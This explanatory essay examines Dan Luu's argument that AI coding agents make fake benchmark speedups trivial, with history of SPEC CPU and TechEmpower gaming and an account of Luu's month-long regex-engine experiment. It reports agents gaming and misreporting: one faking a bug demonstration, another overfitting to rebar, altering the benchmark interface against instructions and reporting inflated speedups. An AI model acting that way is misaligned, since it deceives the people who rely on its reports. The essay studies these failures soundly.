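# Dan Luu's "The benchmarkpocalypse": AI agents and fake performance gains

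## What does the essay claim?

A benchmark is a task, or a fixed set of tasks, that programmers time to compare programs. Companies choose databases and libraries partly on benchmark results, and projects advertise with them. In the second half of 2026, the engineer Dan Luu argued in *The benchmarkpocalypse* that these results had become much less trustworthy. His reason is that a coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs and edits code by itself, can now get an excellent score on a large set of benchmarks without making the program any faster in ordinary use. He also thinks the same agents make real speedups easier to achieve than ever.

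Luu has worked on testing and performance for much of his career. According to his *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (July 2026), he spent the first decade of it at Centaur, a small maker of x86 processors, and left in 2013. He later worked on the index of Microsoft's Bing search engine. On his blog, which goes back to 2013, he often measures things that other people argue about without measuring. In one example, which Simon Willison linked to in 2017, Luu used a 240-frames-per-second camera to time the gap between a keypress and the character appearing on computers from four decades. The 1983 Apple IIe had the shortest delay. The 2026 essay continues a theme from 2021, when Luu complained that most published measurements are poor and that readers generally can't tell which ones to trust.

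Luu also uses coding agents heavily and is aware of their faults. In 2025 he asked Codex, OpenAI's agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent produced a convincing video of the feature working before a certain change and failing after it. Luu tried the same steps by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure, and he responded by using agents more.

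Luu wrote the essay as an experiment in publishing quickly. Agents have cut the time he needs to satisfy his curiosity about something, but not the time he needs to write it up rigorously, so he shares most of his analyses with only a few friends. He tried to write this one in about half an hour, though he suspects he took longer, and he warns that its numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong. He looked at one benchmark for a minute or two and found a fault, then found another in a second benchmark. He fixed both and assumes that more remain. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but such errors matter less for the direction of the main result, because a program that wins by 40% on one set of tests and loses by a factor of ten on another would still look bad even if the measurements were fairly sloppy.

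### The argument

Luu says people have always been able to make their project look good by picking the right microbenchmark, a test that times one small operation, and he regards this as permanent. He once talked to a programming language designer who believed that checking for integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space that holds it) slows programs too much. The designer's evidence was a benchmark that did only integer arithmetic. Real programs do other things as well, so the check slows them proportionally less.

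A benchmark suite, a fixed set of timed tasks, used to offer some protection against fake gains. It covers many kinds of work, so a trick that helps with one task may do nothing for the others. Companies did game large suites before language models existed, but it took skilled engineers a lot of time. Luu's example is a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. To fake a good score on a broad suite, an engineer had to know string-matching algorithms, regex engine design, general code optimization, and SIMD instructions, which let a processor handle several pieces of data in one step. An engine that translates patterns into machine code also requires some compiler expertise.

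Luu says that producing a fake performance gain now takes a few minutes of typing. To demonstrate, he left an agent running for a month in a loop that repeatedly prompted it to continue, with an instruction not to overfit and no real supervision. The resulting regex engine ran 1.4 times as fast as the Rust regex crate, a widely used library, on a respected public benchmark suite, but was about ten times slower on tests from elsewhere.

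Because faking a performance gain now takes so little effort, Luu isn't surprised to see bogus speed claims at least once a week. They often come from a project that has rewritten an existing program in Rust, or from a startup trying to raise money or sell something. When he looks into such a claim, he finds an optimization that improves the benchmark but not real performance. He now presumes by default that a new claim of this sort is false in spirit.

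The experiment shows that an unsupervised agent can produce a misleading score on a serious benchmark suite with almost no human effort. It doesn't show how many announced speedups are misleading. The only evidence for that is Luu's impression of what he sees each week. He presents his own engine instead of singling out anyone else's bad claim, which is considerate but leaves readers with no other cases to check.

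Luu thinks genuine gains are probably happening quietly at many companies. A company that has made its own servers cheaper to run has little reason to announce it, while a startup looking for investors has a strong reason to announce performance gains. If he is right, people who read announcements will see mostly fakes even when most optimization work with agents is sound. Presuming that the gains in a launch post are fake could then be sensible, but it would be a poor way to judge what agents can do.

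Luu's argument for the genuine gains is mostly about cost. At Bing he saw a very senior engineer write several custom compilers for different parts of the search index, because each part needed a different trade-off between compile time and the speed of the compiled code. Hardly any employer would pay for such work, and few people could do it. Luu thinks an agent in a loop makes this kind of code many orders of magnitude cheaper. He sees no reason for anyone to adopt his regex engine, which is slower overall than an existing, robust library. But it is faster for some uses, and he finds it plausible that people will one day have agents write specialized versions of much larger software, such as databases.

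### Overfitting, cheating and bad measurement

Luu uses "reward hack", "overfit" and "cheat" almost interchangeably. A small case from October 2026 helps distinguish them. Campfire is a group-chat application for the web, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A shared benchmark suite compares eight of these versions by requesting the same few pages from each as fast as possible. The code that sends the requests, times them and checks the answers is called the harness. According to intertwingly's *What the Campfire Benchmark Measures* (2026), this harness is carefully made. It checks the content of every response and audits every written message against the database.

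The benchmark also has all sixteen simulated readers share one logged-in user. Each of the eight versions keeps a copy of every page it builds for a user and discards the copies when the database changes. With a single user, nearly every request after the first gets a stored copy. The C version delivers 137,524 chat-room pages a second this way, while the original, in Ruby on Rails, delivers 4,101. These are real differences in how fast the versions return stored pages. But in a busy chat with many people, new messages would keep clearing the copies, and the software would have to build pages afresh much more often.

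The blog had to correct an earlier report for this reason. It had reported that a version of Campfire generated by a tool called Roundhouse beat another programmer's hand-written port on several kinds of page, but only the generated version had the page store. With the store switched off, the hand-written port built those pages 2.8 to 4.2 times faster than the generated version.

Overfitting means tuning a program to the tests used to judge it, so that it does worse on other inputs. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Storing pages is a respectable technique and the stored pages are correct, but the Campfire scores are still a poor guide to performance in a crowded chat room. The usual way to detect overfitting is a holdout, a set of tests hidden from whoever is optimizing. A run with several hundred different users would have served as one here. Machine learning researchers have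 long used holdouts too. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' account of the field's benchmarks, they can do anything with the training data but rank their models on separate test data.

Cheating in the harness is different from overfitting. If a version of Campfire recognized the test client and skipped the password check for it, or an agent with access to the timing code made the clock run slow, the score would go up but pages would load no faster for users. Such a trick can survive a holdout, because the same altered clock would time the hidden tests. Someone can expose it by reading the code or by using a harness that the agent can't change. Researchers use "reward hacking" for any way of raising a measured score that defeats the purpose of the measurement. Such tampering is the clearest case, but the term also covers deliberate overfitting, which may be why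 Luu switches so freely between the terms.

Another problem is incompetent benchmarking, where the person measuring makes a mistake. The original Campfire announcement was partly an example, since it compared a program that had a page store with one that lacked it and presented the result as a difference in how fast they build pages. Luu has written a series of exercises on the subject. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* shows readers a popular table of rough performance figures, with 5,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gives them time to think about it before the answer. The problem also affected his own essay. A coding agent wrote benchmarks that he used to test the regex engine, and when he looked at what they measured, he decided that some made no sense to include, at least at equal weight. A holdout doesn't prevent such mistakes, because someone can build the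 holdout badly too.

As Luu describes it, the regex engine's failure was overfitting. The agent made it fast on the suite it could see, but it was slow elsewhere. The experiment is therefore good evidence about overfitting but weak evidence about tampering. Luu writes that agents supply benchmark cheating "whether or not you want the cheating", so the people behind the weekly claims could publish false speedups in good faith if they let an agent do the tuning and never looked closely.

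### The "vulnpocalypse"

Luu's title is a play on "vulnpocalypse", a word from computer security. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote on 8 April in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026) that people in the field had been using the word for about six months and that he didn't know who had coined it. He uses it for the point at which language models find unknown flaws in software, and write working attacks on them, faster than anyone can repair the flaws. The newsletter Cybersecurity Compass quotes a broader definition by the security writer Anton Chuvakin that also includes the resulting damage.

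Mogull's article was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release, and gave it only to selected companies so that they could strengthen their software first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, put the number at roughly 50 organizations. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

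Within a few months the effects reached the people who install updates. Microsoft fixed more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited. Hendrix and Faler report in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that the number of flaws publicly disclosed that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total. They also cite a November report in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

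Hendrix and Faler counted at least 25 names for all this, eight of them ending in "-pocalypse". Not everyone likes the habit. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recalled in August that a presenter at a public session had wanted to kill the word "vulnpocalypse" because it wasn't accurate. Her own worry was that an unserious name, and talk that makes a threat sound unsolvable, make it harder to act. Both complaints would apply to Luu's coinage, though he makes smaller claims for his subject. He offers it as closely related to the security problem and less serious, and says he hasn't seen much discussion of it. (He reads little technology news, so that last remark doesn't count for much.)

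The two problems share a cause. Mogull describes Mythos as spreading an ability that used to require years of specialized expertise, and Luu says nearly the same about low-level optimization. But the problems differ in how easily anyone can check the output. A person who receives a vulnerability report can often test it by running an exploit, a piece of code that carries out the attack. If the attack works, there is little doubt that the vulnerability is real. Mythos found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to turn any of them into a successful remote attack. Such a failure doesn't prove a flaw harmless, because a better attacker may succeed.

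Repeating the test does much less to verify a speed claim. Anyone who reruns the Campfire suite should get roughly the published ranking, because the server really does return the pages that fast. But rerunning it doesn't show whether the timed work resembles the work that users need done. To find that out, somebody has to read the harness, notice the shared login and switch off the page store. Luu thinks that formerly trustworthy benchmarks now mean nothing "unless you audit the result or trust someone who did".

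In practice, security reports are not so easy to check either. Luu's July post describes how Dennis Snell, a programmer, spent a day going through reports that Anthropic had generated with Mythos and forwarded to his employer. Some described real vulnerabilities, but many were junk. The simplest way to filter them would be to discard every report for which an agent can't build an exploit, but Luu found that the best public models refused to write and run exploits, even for users with the standard approval for security work. So unverified reports pile up in security too, even though many of them could be tested decisively.

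Luu's ranking of the two problems still seems right. An unpatched flaw can let an attacker into systems whose owners did nothing except run common software. Mogull expects tens of thousands of organizations to stay exposed even after software makers have fixed their code, because these organizations can't install patches fast enough or don't know what software they are running. A false speedup mostly hurts those who believe it, who may adopt a slower library or invest in a weak company. False speedups are also much harder to count. Security researchers disclose vulnerabilities publicly and others tally them, so we know that the 2026 count passed 100,000. Nobody keeps such a tally of false speedups, and the only figure is Luu's "at least once a week".

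## How were benchmark suites gamed before language models?

Luu's argument depends on broad benchmark suites having been harder to game in the past, since otherwise agents would have changed little. His example of gaming before agents comes from SPEC CPU, a suite that computer makers have used since 1989 to compare processors. An industry consortium, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), maintains the suite.

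### How SPEC CPU scores work

SPEC CPU is a set of programs, distributed as source code, that do real work or were adapted from programs that did. A manufacturer compiles them, runs them on its own machine and submits the results. It can't change the source code, but it can choose the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, and large manufacturers often write their own. So most gaming of SPEC CPU has happened inside compilers.

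Each program's score is a reference time divided by the measured time. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (FP Rate)* (2026), for example, a program that solves Einstein's equations took 103.4 seconds. The reference time was 858 seconds, so its score was 8.30. The reference times come from an old machine, which for the 2017 edition was a Sun server, according to Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*.

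SPEC combines the scores with a geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n scores. SPECfp2000, the part of the 2000 edition that tests arithmetic on fractional numbers, has 14 programs, so

overall score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₄)^(1/14)

If one of the fourteen programs becomes k times faster and the rest stay the same, the overall score grows by a factor of the fourteenth root of k. Doubling one program's speed adds only 5%, which limits the effect of narrow tricks, but there is no cap on how much one program can contribute. A tenfold gain on a single program adds 18%.

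These scores helped sell expensive machines. When Sun Microsystems put a faster processor into its Sun Blade 2000 workstation, it advertised SPECfp2000 leads of 46% and 108% over two machines from its competitor SGI, according to ServerWatch's *Sun Microsystems Ups Sun Blade 2000, Freezes Price*.

### Sun and 179.art

The program 179.art uses a simulated neural network to recognize objects in an image. In November 2001, Sun ran it on a 900 MHz workstation with an early version of its next compiler. SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2001) for that machine lists a time of 31.8 seconds for art, against a reference time of 2,600 seconds, and a score of 8,176. In that edition, SPEC divided the reference time by the measured time and multiplied by 100 to get the score. With Sun's standard settings, the other thirteen programs scored between 286 and 1,463.

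Luu had already written about this case in *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?*, which describes a compiler tweak that "essentially re-wrote the benchmark kernel", the part of the program that does the main calculation. That post is mostly about car makers, who he thinks behave the same way. In 2012 the IIHS, an American organization that crash-tests cars, added a test in which only a small part of the car's front hits the obstacle. People had suspected since at least the 1990s that such crashes caused many deaths, but of the twelve makes Luu examined, only Volvo had been building cars that did well in them.

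Sun's exact method is unclear. By the end of November 2001, programmers on the newsgroup comp.arch were discussing it in a thread titled "Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?". They thought Sun had changed how the program's data is arranged in memory or the order in which the program reads it.

That order matters because memory is much slower than the processor, so the processor fetches a whole block of neighbouring numbers at once and keeps it in a small, fast memory called the cache. As an SGI manual explains in *Chapter 6. Optimizing Cache Utilization*, the time spent loading any part of a block that the program doesn't use is wasted. If a block holds eight numbers, a program that reads a table in stored order needs one fetch for every eight numbers. If it jumps ahead by a whole row at each step, it may need a fetch for every number and leave the other seven unused. A compiler can fix this by swapping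 the table's rows and columns in memory. The program then does the same arithmetic and gets the same answer, but spends much less time waiting for memory.

The developers of GCC, a free compiler, later built transformations of this kind and tried them on art. According to *Matrix Reorganization*, storing each table as one continuous block made art 35% faster, and also swapping rows and columns made it twice as fast. Combining this with a rearrangement of the program's data records gave a fivefold gain. Better data layout could therefore explain a large part of Sun's gain, though GCC's gains were well below a factor of 12.

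Luu's factor of 12 is at the high end. John McCalpin, who worked on processor performance at Sun's competitor IBM, put the gain at a factor of 7.1 on early 900 MHz Sun machines in *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark* (McCalpin, 2003). The gain looks smaller still on machines with a 750 MHz processor. SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* for one such machine, from October 2001, lists a time of 353 seconds for art. A SPEC result from a month later lists 97.4 seconds for a different 750 MHz model with the new compiler, which is 3.6 times as fast. A factor of 12 on one of fourteen programs raises the overall score by 19%, in line with the 20% that Luu gives, while 7.1 raises it by 15% and 3.6 by 10%.

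On the 900 MHz machine, dividing art's score by 12 would lower the overall score from 629 to about 527, a big difference for a buyer. In September 2000, an older version of the 900 MHz chip, with an older compiler, had scored 427 in SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2000). Art accounts for about half of the rise from 427 to 629, and Sun's other progress accounts for the rest.

Participants in the 2001 thread disagreed about whether the transformation was useful outside the benchmark. Greg Lindahl pointed out that some compilers for vector machines, a kind of supercomputer, already had it, but that real programs rarely needed it. McCalpin (2001) agreed, because programmers had already fixed most of the old code that read its data in the wrong order. Erik Corry replied that many people who care about SPECfp run software written by physicists, engineers and mathematicians, who know their own subjects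 better than programming. A compiler that reorganizes such code could therefore be worth having.

GCC's developers had much the same argument when they considered their own version. Jacobowitz (2006) asked how often it was useful outside SPEC. Daniel Berlin expected it to help Fortran programs and others that work heavily on arrays of numbers, but Jacobowitz still wanted to know whether such cases were common enough in real code. Around 2009 a developer wrote that GCC contained something like the "art hack" but didn't enable it at any optimization level. Paolo Bonzini added in reply that GCC had a couple of other optimizations inspired by benchmarks. The GCC team may have had other reasons for leaving the transformation off, such as the risk of bugs, but they evidently didn't think it would help ordinary users much.

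In 2003 Sun did something similar with 171.swim, a simulation of shallow water on a square grid. The program updates every grid point at each time step, and normally it rereads all its data from memory each time. Sun's compiler apparently used time-skewing, which calculates several time steps for one part of the grid while that part's data is still in the cache. McCalpin found that swim ran 4.6 times as fast. He calculated that the two tricks together raised Sun's score by about 28%.

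McCalpin, who had co-written a technical report on time-skewing, called applying it automatically to swim's source code "heroic (or masochistic?)". The code spreads each update over three subroutines and treats the edges of the grid separately, so the compiler had to recognize many special cases. He considered the result valid, but expected it to be so brittle that customers couldn't tell whether their own programs would benefit. Swim was much simpler than current ocean models, and almost any added realism would have prevented the compiler from applying time-skewing.

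IBM also spent heavily on swim. The program contains a loop that adds up values so that a scientist can check that the simulation hasn't gone wrong. A scientist would run it once every few hundred steps, but the 2000 edition of SPEC ran it at every step. SPEC had also added a line that stopped many compilers from putting the loop in an efficient order. According to McCalpin, this made most affected machines at least twice as slow on swim. For a customer, he would have corrected the source code, but SPEC didn't allow that. He had to spend a lot of time getting IBM's compiler team to handle this kind of loop instead, which cost far more. IBM's work made swim faster by removing a slowdown that SPEC had introduced, so it's hard to call the work either cheating or a gain for customers.

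### SPEC's rule and Intel's compilers

People had complained about such practices for years. In December 1993, Microprocessor Report's *Stupid Compiler Tricks* objected that some companies were in effect reconfiguring the SPEC programs. In newsgroup posts from 1995 and 1996, John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, tried to distinguish acceptable optimizations from unacceptable ones. He saw nothing wrong with using benchmarks to find weaknesses in a compiler, since the repairs often help other programs too. He regarded it as progress when a general improvement in how compilers handle large tables made SPEC's matrix300 program useless as a test. His scale ran from there to optimizations that make little sense outside one benchmark and, at the far end, to a Fortran compiler that searched its input for the word "DONGARRA". If the compiler found the word, it treated the program as the Linpack benchmark,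 which it could then translate perfectly.

A case involving Intel prompted Mashey's posts. Several companies had written compilers that recognized a few lines of eqntott, one of the programs in the 1992 edition, which raised their overall integer score by about 20%. Intel's version had a bug that made the program leave a loop too early. The program still gave the right answer on SPEC's input data, so the suite's own check missed the bug. Engineers at Motorola or IBM, both competitors, apparently found it.

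Rule 1.4 of SPEC CPU 2017 is meant to encourage widely applicable optimizations. In 2024 SPEC applied it to Intel results. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* drew attention to a new notice in the official records, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* put the number of affected results at more than 2,600. All involved Intel's Xeon processors and its oneAPI compiler. The program at issue was xalancbmk, which converts XML documents and appears in the suite in two versions.

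One of the results with the notice is from March 2023. SPEC ruled in the notice that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a narrowly applicable optimization. SPEC refused to publish any more results that used the optimization, but left the old ones in its database for historical reference. "Invalidates" is therefore a little strong, since a buyer can still find the old scores and has to read the compiler notes to learn of the problem. The 2017 edition's integer score covers ten programs, so doubling the speed of xalancbmk alone would raise it by about 7%.

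An optimization can meet one part of the ruling without meeting the other. Sun's engineers presumably studied art closely before they changed their compiler, but rearranging data is a general technique that might help other programs too. The 2001 records for art carry no such notice. McCalpin asked in 2003 how many variants of a program a compiler has to handle before its optimization stops being a "benchmark special". SPEC's rule leaves that judgement to a committee of competing companies.

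### TechEmpower and the volunteers

Compiler teams at large companies gamed benchmarks, and so did people who worked on web frameworks, which are ready-made code for building websites. The software consultancy TechEmpower began comparing these frameworks in 2013. According to Nägeli's *TechEmpower Framework Benchmarks are now Archived*, the first round covered 25 of them. By the time the project closed on 24 March 2026, it covered hundreds of frameworks in dozens of languages and had published more than 20 rounds of results. In its closing announcement, TechEmpower credited the community with adding and maintaining almost all of the entries. Accepting entries from the community made the project large, but the people who wrote a framework's entry often wanted that framework to win.

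The announcement doesn't discuss gaming, so the best evidence is a forum discussion, *Sunsetting the Techempower Framework Benchmarks*, in which several contributors commented under pseudonyms. One had submitted optimizations and lost most of their trust in the results after reading other people's entries. They said some frameworks weren't ready for real use or had shortcuts for a single test. As this contributor remembered, one test required several separate database updates, and some entries merged them into one complex command. Another commenter mentioned entries that left out the date a web server should send with each page, or reused an old one. A third had written a web server from scratch to rank as high as possible, and remembered it as a lot of fun.

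Others in the discussion still found the results useful for rough comparisons, such as whether one framework was twice as fast as another. One had used them at work to argue against colleagues who wanted to rewrite everything in the Go language, and didn't mind that the winning code was barely recognizable as the framework it represented. Nobody showed that TechEmpower stopped because of gaming, and one commenter complained that the announcement gave no reason.

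### How much work did it take?

Luu is right that gaming SPEC CPU took rare skills. The swim trick needed people who understood both compilers and the program's numerical methods, and the company had to own a compiler to put it in. The cost is less clear, because McCalpin says IBM spent a great deal of time and money but gives no figure, and there is no comparable account from Sun or Intel.

A company could raise its overall score by gaming just one program, because a huge speedup on one program raises the geometric mean of the whole suite. Sun gained perhaps 15 or 20% this way on a suite of fourteen programs. To gain 40%, the lead that Luu's agent reported for its regex engine, a company would have to make a single program 111 times faster or find tricks for several.

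TechEmpower's benchmarks were easier to game. They covered many frameworks but only a few tasks, and a competent web programmer could merge database updates without knowing anything about compilers. Writing a fast web server takes much more skill, but a volunteer did it for fun. Luu's claim about the past therefore holds for suites with many different tasks but is too strong for narrower ones, where one motivated person could already do a lot.

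Detecting the gaming also took skill. SPEC has always published each program's time along with the overall score, and its records list the compiler settings. Anyone could see that art's score was far out of line, and McCalpin noticed a new setting in Sun's results for swim. He could work out what it probably did because he had spent years on the same problem, and he had a reason to look because IBM was competing with Sun. Even so, more than 2,600 Intel results were public before SPEC ruled. A startup that announces a faster library today may have no competitor with as much expertise and as much reason to check.

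## What happened when an agent spent a month building a regex engine?

FRE, the regex engine Luu's agent built, did very well on one set of tests and badly on another, largely because of how regex engines get their speed.

### How a regex engine gets fast

A regular expression, or regex, is a short pattern that can match many strings. For example, `colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour", because the question mark makes the u optional, and `[0-9]+` matches any run of digits. Programmers use regexes to search source code or pull dates and addresses out of log files.

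Many fast engines turn the pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the text one character at a time. Take `ab+c`, which matches an a, then one or more b's, then a c. The automaton starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 when it reads an a. A b then takes it to state 2, where it stays while it keeps reading b's. If it reads a c in state 2, it has found a match. Any other character sends it back to state 0, or to state 1 if that character is an a. The engine keeps these moves in a table, so each character takes one lookup, however complicated the pattern is. The blog post *RE#*, about an engine of that name written in F#, reports three or four machine instructions per character.

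In the worst case, the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the pattern. Engines such as the Rust regex crate usually avoid this by building the table lazily, adding a state only when a search first reaches it.

Other engines use backtracking. They try one way of matching the pattern and, if it fails, go back and try another. This makes some extra features easy to support, but the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The pattern `(a+)*b$` matches any number of groups of a's, followed by a b at the end of the text. There are 2^(n−1) ways to divide a run of n a's into groups, and if the text doesn't end in a b, a simple backtracking engine tries all of them before reporting that there is no match. *RE#* describes a browser taking ten seconds to run this pattern on a text of about thirty characters.

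The largest speedups come from running the regex matcher on as little of the text as possible. In *Regex engine internals as a library*, BurntSushi gives the example of `foo\w+`, which matches "foo" followed by more letters or digits. Every match has to begin with "foo", so the engine first searches for that plain string and runs the slower regex matcher only where it finds one. The plain-string search is very fast because SIMD instructions compare many characters at once. The engine picks two characters of the string that are probably rare, scans for both in the right positions, and compares the whole string only where it finds both. In BurntSushi's experience, a good plain-string search is often at least ten times as fast as any general regex method.

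BurntSushi is the online name of Andrew Gallant, who wrote the Rust regex crate (a "crate" is a Rust library). Work began in April 2014, and a later rewrite of the matching engines took more than three years. The crate contains several engines and picks between them for each search. It often runs a fast engine to find where a match starts and ends, then a slower one on just that text to find which part matched each bracketed group in the pattern.

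A lot of this picking is guesswork. BurntSushi calls choosing which strings to look for "a dark art", because the best choice depends on text the engine hasn't read yet. The crate's rules treat Z as much rarer than a, and spaces as so common that looking for them is usually a waste of time. These rules come from experience with ordinary text and work well on it. An agent that sees only one benchmark suite can tune the same kind of rule to fit that suite's patterns and texts, and the resulting code may look respectable.

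An engine can also translate each pattern into machine code, so that the processor runs instructions made for that pattern instead of looking up moves in a table. The translation itself takes time, so it saves time overall only in long searches or when a program reuses the same pattern many times. FRE has an optional mode that does this, and it can take several seconds to prepare a pattern.

### What rebar measures

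FRE's good score comes from rebar, BurntSushi's public benchmark suite for regex engines. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates rebar to January 2023 and lists its description, a "biased barometer" based on "a curated set of tasks". The word "biased" fits because BurntSushi wrote one of the competing engines and chose the tasks, and any choice of tasks will favour some designs over others.

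rebar's *Benchmark Definition* lists seven kinds of task. One counts all the matches in a single long text. Another counts the matching lines, which means running a separate search on every line. A third times only how long the engine takes to prepare a pattern, and most of the rest are variations on counting. An example in the document looks for the name Holmes with a word on either side of it in a Sherlock Holmes text, where the right answer is 137.

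If an engine gets the wrong count, rebar throws the measurement away. This catches an engine that saves time by missing matches. But rebar checks only the count, so an engine that gets the right count in some unintended way will pass.

Each engine also needs a small program that connects it to rebar. That program reads the test, runs the search repeatedly, and prints the time and the count for each run. So whoever adds an engine to rebar also writes the code that times it.

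The tests reflect a good deal of knowledge about where engines go wrong. SerpApi's *faster regular expression engines in ruby* quotes rebar's explanation of one group, in which every pattern is a plain string. These tests show whether an engine detects that it doesn't need its regex machinery, and how its speed changes when matching ignores case or the text isn't in plain English letters.

Even so, the mix of tasks matters a great deal. RE#, which was built by people, is also advertised as the world's fastest regex engine. It reads the text from right to left to mark where matches could start, then from left to right to find where they end. This is very efficient for finding every match, but according to its blog post, it would make no sense to start from the end of a terabyte log file when a program wants only the first match. A suite full of first-match tests could make the same engine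 look terrible. Unlike most engines, RE# also always takes the longest possible match, and the post partly attributes its speed to this rule. The post discloses all of this, so readers can decide whether the engine suits them.

Luu summarizes the rebar results as the geometric mean of FRE's speed ratios against the Rust crate across all the tests. He doubts this is the right summary, because it weights every test equally and rebar's tests, unlike SPEC CPU's, aren't presented as a set to be combined into one overall score. A good summary would require knowing how people use regexes, and Luu says he knows "approximately zero" about that. He thinks a fair one might need two numbers, or a hundred.

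### The first score and the holdout

Luu gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the strongest publicly available models, access to rebar. He told the agent not to overfit and to run the tests the way rebar runs them, then left it running in a loop. After about two weeks, FRE roughly matched the Rust crate. After another two weeks, the agent reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast as the crate. Based on that report, Luu could have announced the fastest regex engine in the world.

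He then needed tests that the agent hadn't worked on. The first few sets he found were already part of rebar. He didn't trust an agent to invent good tests, and he didn't know enough about regex performance to judge them himself. He settled on the benchmarks for ripgrep, another BurntSushi program, which searches files for lines that match a regex. Rebar had left these benchmarks out because they are large. BurntSushi's *ripgrep is faster than {grep, ag, git grep, ucg, pt, sift}* presented 25 of them in 2016, covering searches through single files and huge directories. A coding agent wrote the holdout tests, so it presumably turned ripgrep's benchmarks into searches that both engines could run.

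On this holdout, FRE was ten times slower than the Rust crate. The true result was worse, because the average leaves out searches that Luu didn't wait to finish. He had to exclude them because a search that never finishes has a speed ratio of zero, which would make the whole geometric mean zero. He blames an "algorithmic blow-up" but doesn't say which kind. The `(a+)*b$` example shows how one can arise in a backtracking engine, but automata can blow up too. The Rust crate's design rules out exponential search times, and most users would probably mind a search that never ends more than one that takes ten times as long.

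A 40% lead on one suite seems hard to reconcile with a tenfold deficit on another. The arithmetic of the geometric mean explains part of it. Imagine a suite of 40 tests and a new engine that is 100 times as fast as the old one on four of them, but runs at only 0.9 times the old speed on the other 36. Its score is

(100⁴ × 0.9³⁶)^(1/40) ≈ 1.44

so its makers could advertise a 44% speedup for an engine that is slower on nine tests out of ten. If every test originally took one second, the full set took 40 seconds with the old engine and takes 40.04 seconds with the new one. Someone whose work resembles the 36 tests would lose 10% of their speed by switching. The geometric mean isn't even a bad choice here, since an ordinary average of the 40 ratios would be 10.8.

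FRE's own score came from many tests. In Luu's plots of a later version, FRE tends to be ahead across rebar, with some exceptions. The agent had a month to improve one test after another, and Luu's follow-up post, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, contains a clue to how it did so. The post includes a very long search that OpenAI's agent Codex ran on his laptop, apparently while working on FRE. The search lists function names, including `formal_rebar_url_exact_fixture_uses_certified_execution`. A fixture is a fixed input for a test. The name suggests that the agent had given a particular rebar test about web addresses its own route through the engine, then written a check that the engine kept using it. A function name is thin evidence of what the code does, but this one is what one would expect in an engine tuned case by case.

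Luu next told the agent that he would also judge FRE on hidden tests, which he thinks works better than telling an agent not to overfit. FRE became about four times faster on the holdout, where it was now 2.4 times slower than the crate. It was four times slower than the crate when he left out the tests that he thought made little sense.

That last figure depends on a choice Luu made after seeing results, in a field he says he doesn't know, so 2.4 is the safer number even if he is right that some tests were silly. It's also hard to say which searches are typical now that agents do so many of them. In his follow-up, Luu looked at about a month of ripgrep searches that Codex had run on his laptop. The median pattern was 55 characters long, more than he would expect to type by hand, and about 94% of the patterns occurred only once. He doesn't suggest that his laptop is representative, but benchmarks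 from 2016 can't have been designed for agents.

### The changed interface

Luu describes FRE's failure as overfitting in the main text of the essay. Shortly before publishing it, he spent another minute on the rebar results and found that the agent had also cheated, so he called the original result "doubly fake". He had told the agent to run the tests the way rebar runs them, but it had changed the interface between the benchmark and the engine, which allowed FRE to make extra optimizations. With the proper interface, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust crate.

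If both figures describe the same code, the changed interface made FRE look 2.1 times as fast as it was (1.4 × 1.5). But the code may have differed somewhat, because the agent had worked on the holdout problem in between, and making FRE more general could have slowed it on rebar. Luu doesn't explain what the new interface allowed. Hypothetically, an interface could let the caller request only the number of matches, so that the engine needn't record their positions.

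The correction also makes the overfitting look smaller. At first, FRE seemed to do 14 times worse on the holdout than on rebar, relative to the crate (1.4 × 10). If the changed interface was already inflating the rebar score by a factor of 2.1, the real gap was closer to 7. After the agent learned of the holdout, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the crate on rebar and 2.4 times slower on the holdout, which reduced the gap to 1.6.

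FRE is better evidence of tampering than the essay's main text suggests, and somewhat weaker evidence that an agent can beat a broad suite by overfitting alone. Luu uses it to show that an agent can easily get a high score on a comprehensive suite while overfitting to it. But after a month of work aimed at rebar's tests, FRE was still slower than the crate when run through rebar's own interface, as anyone who ran the published version of rebar would have seen. Rebar's broad set of tests did offer some protection, and the agent got around it by changing how the tests ran.

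Luu then let an agent work on FRE for a few more hours, and it reported that FRE was 1.28 times as fast as the crate. He spent another minute looking for cheating and found several problems. With those fixed, FRE was 1.4 times slower. He left an agent running overnight, and by morning FRE was supposedly 1.5 times as fast, at which point he stopped checking.

| Stage | First figure | After a closer look |
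|---|---|---|
| After about a month | 1.4× faster than the Rust crate on rebar | About 10× slower on the holdout, leaving out searches that took too long |
| After the agent heard of the holdout | 2.4× slower on the holdout | 4× slower on the tests that seemed to matter |
| Before publication | 1.4× faster on rebar | 1.5× slower with rebar's proper interface |
| After a few more hours | 1.28× faster on rebar | 1.4× slower with more cheats removed |
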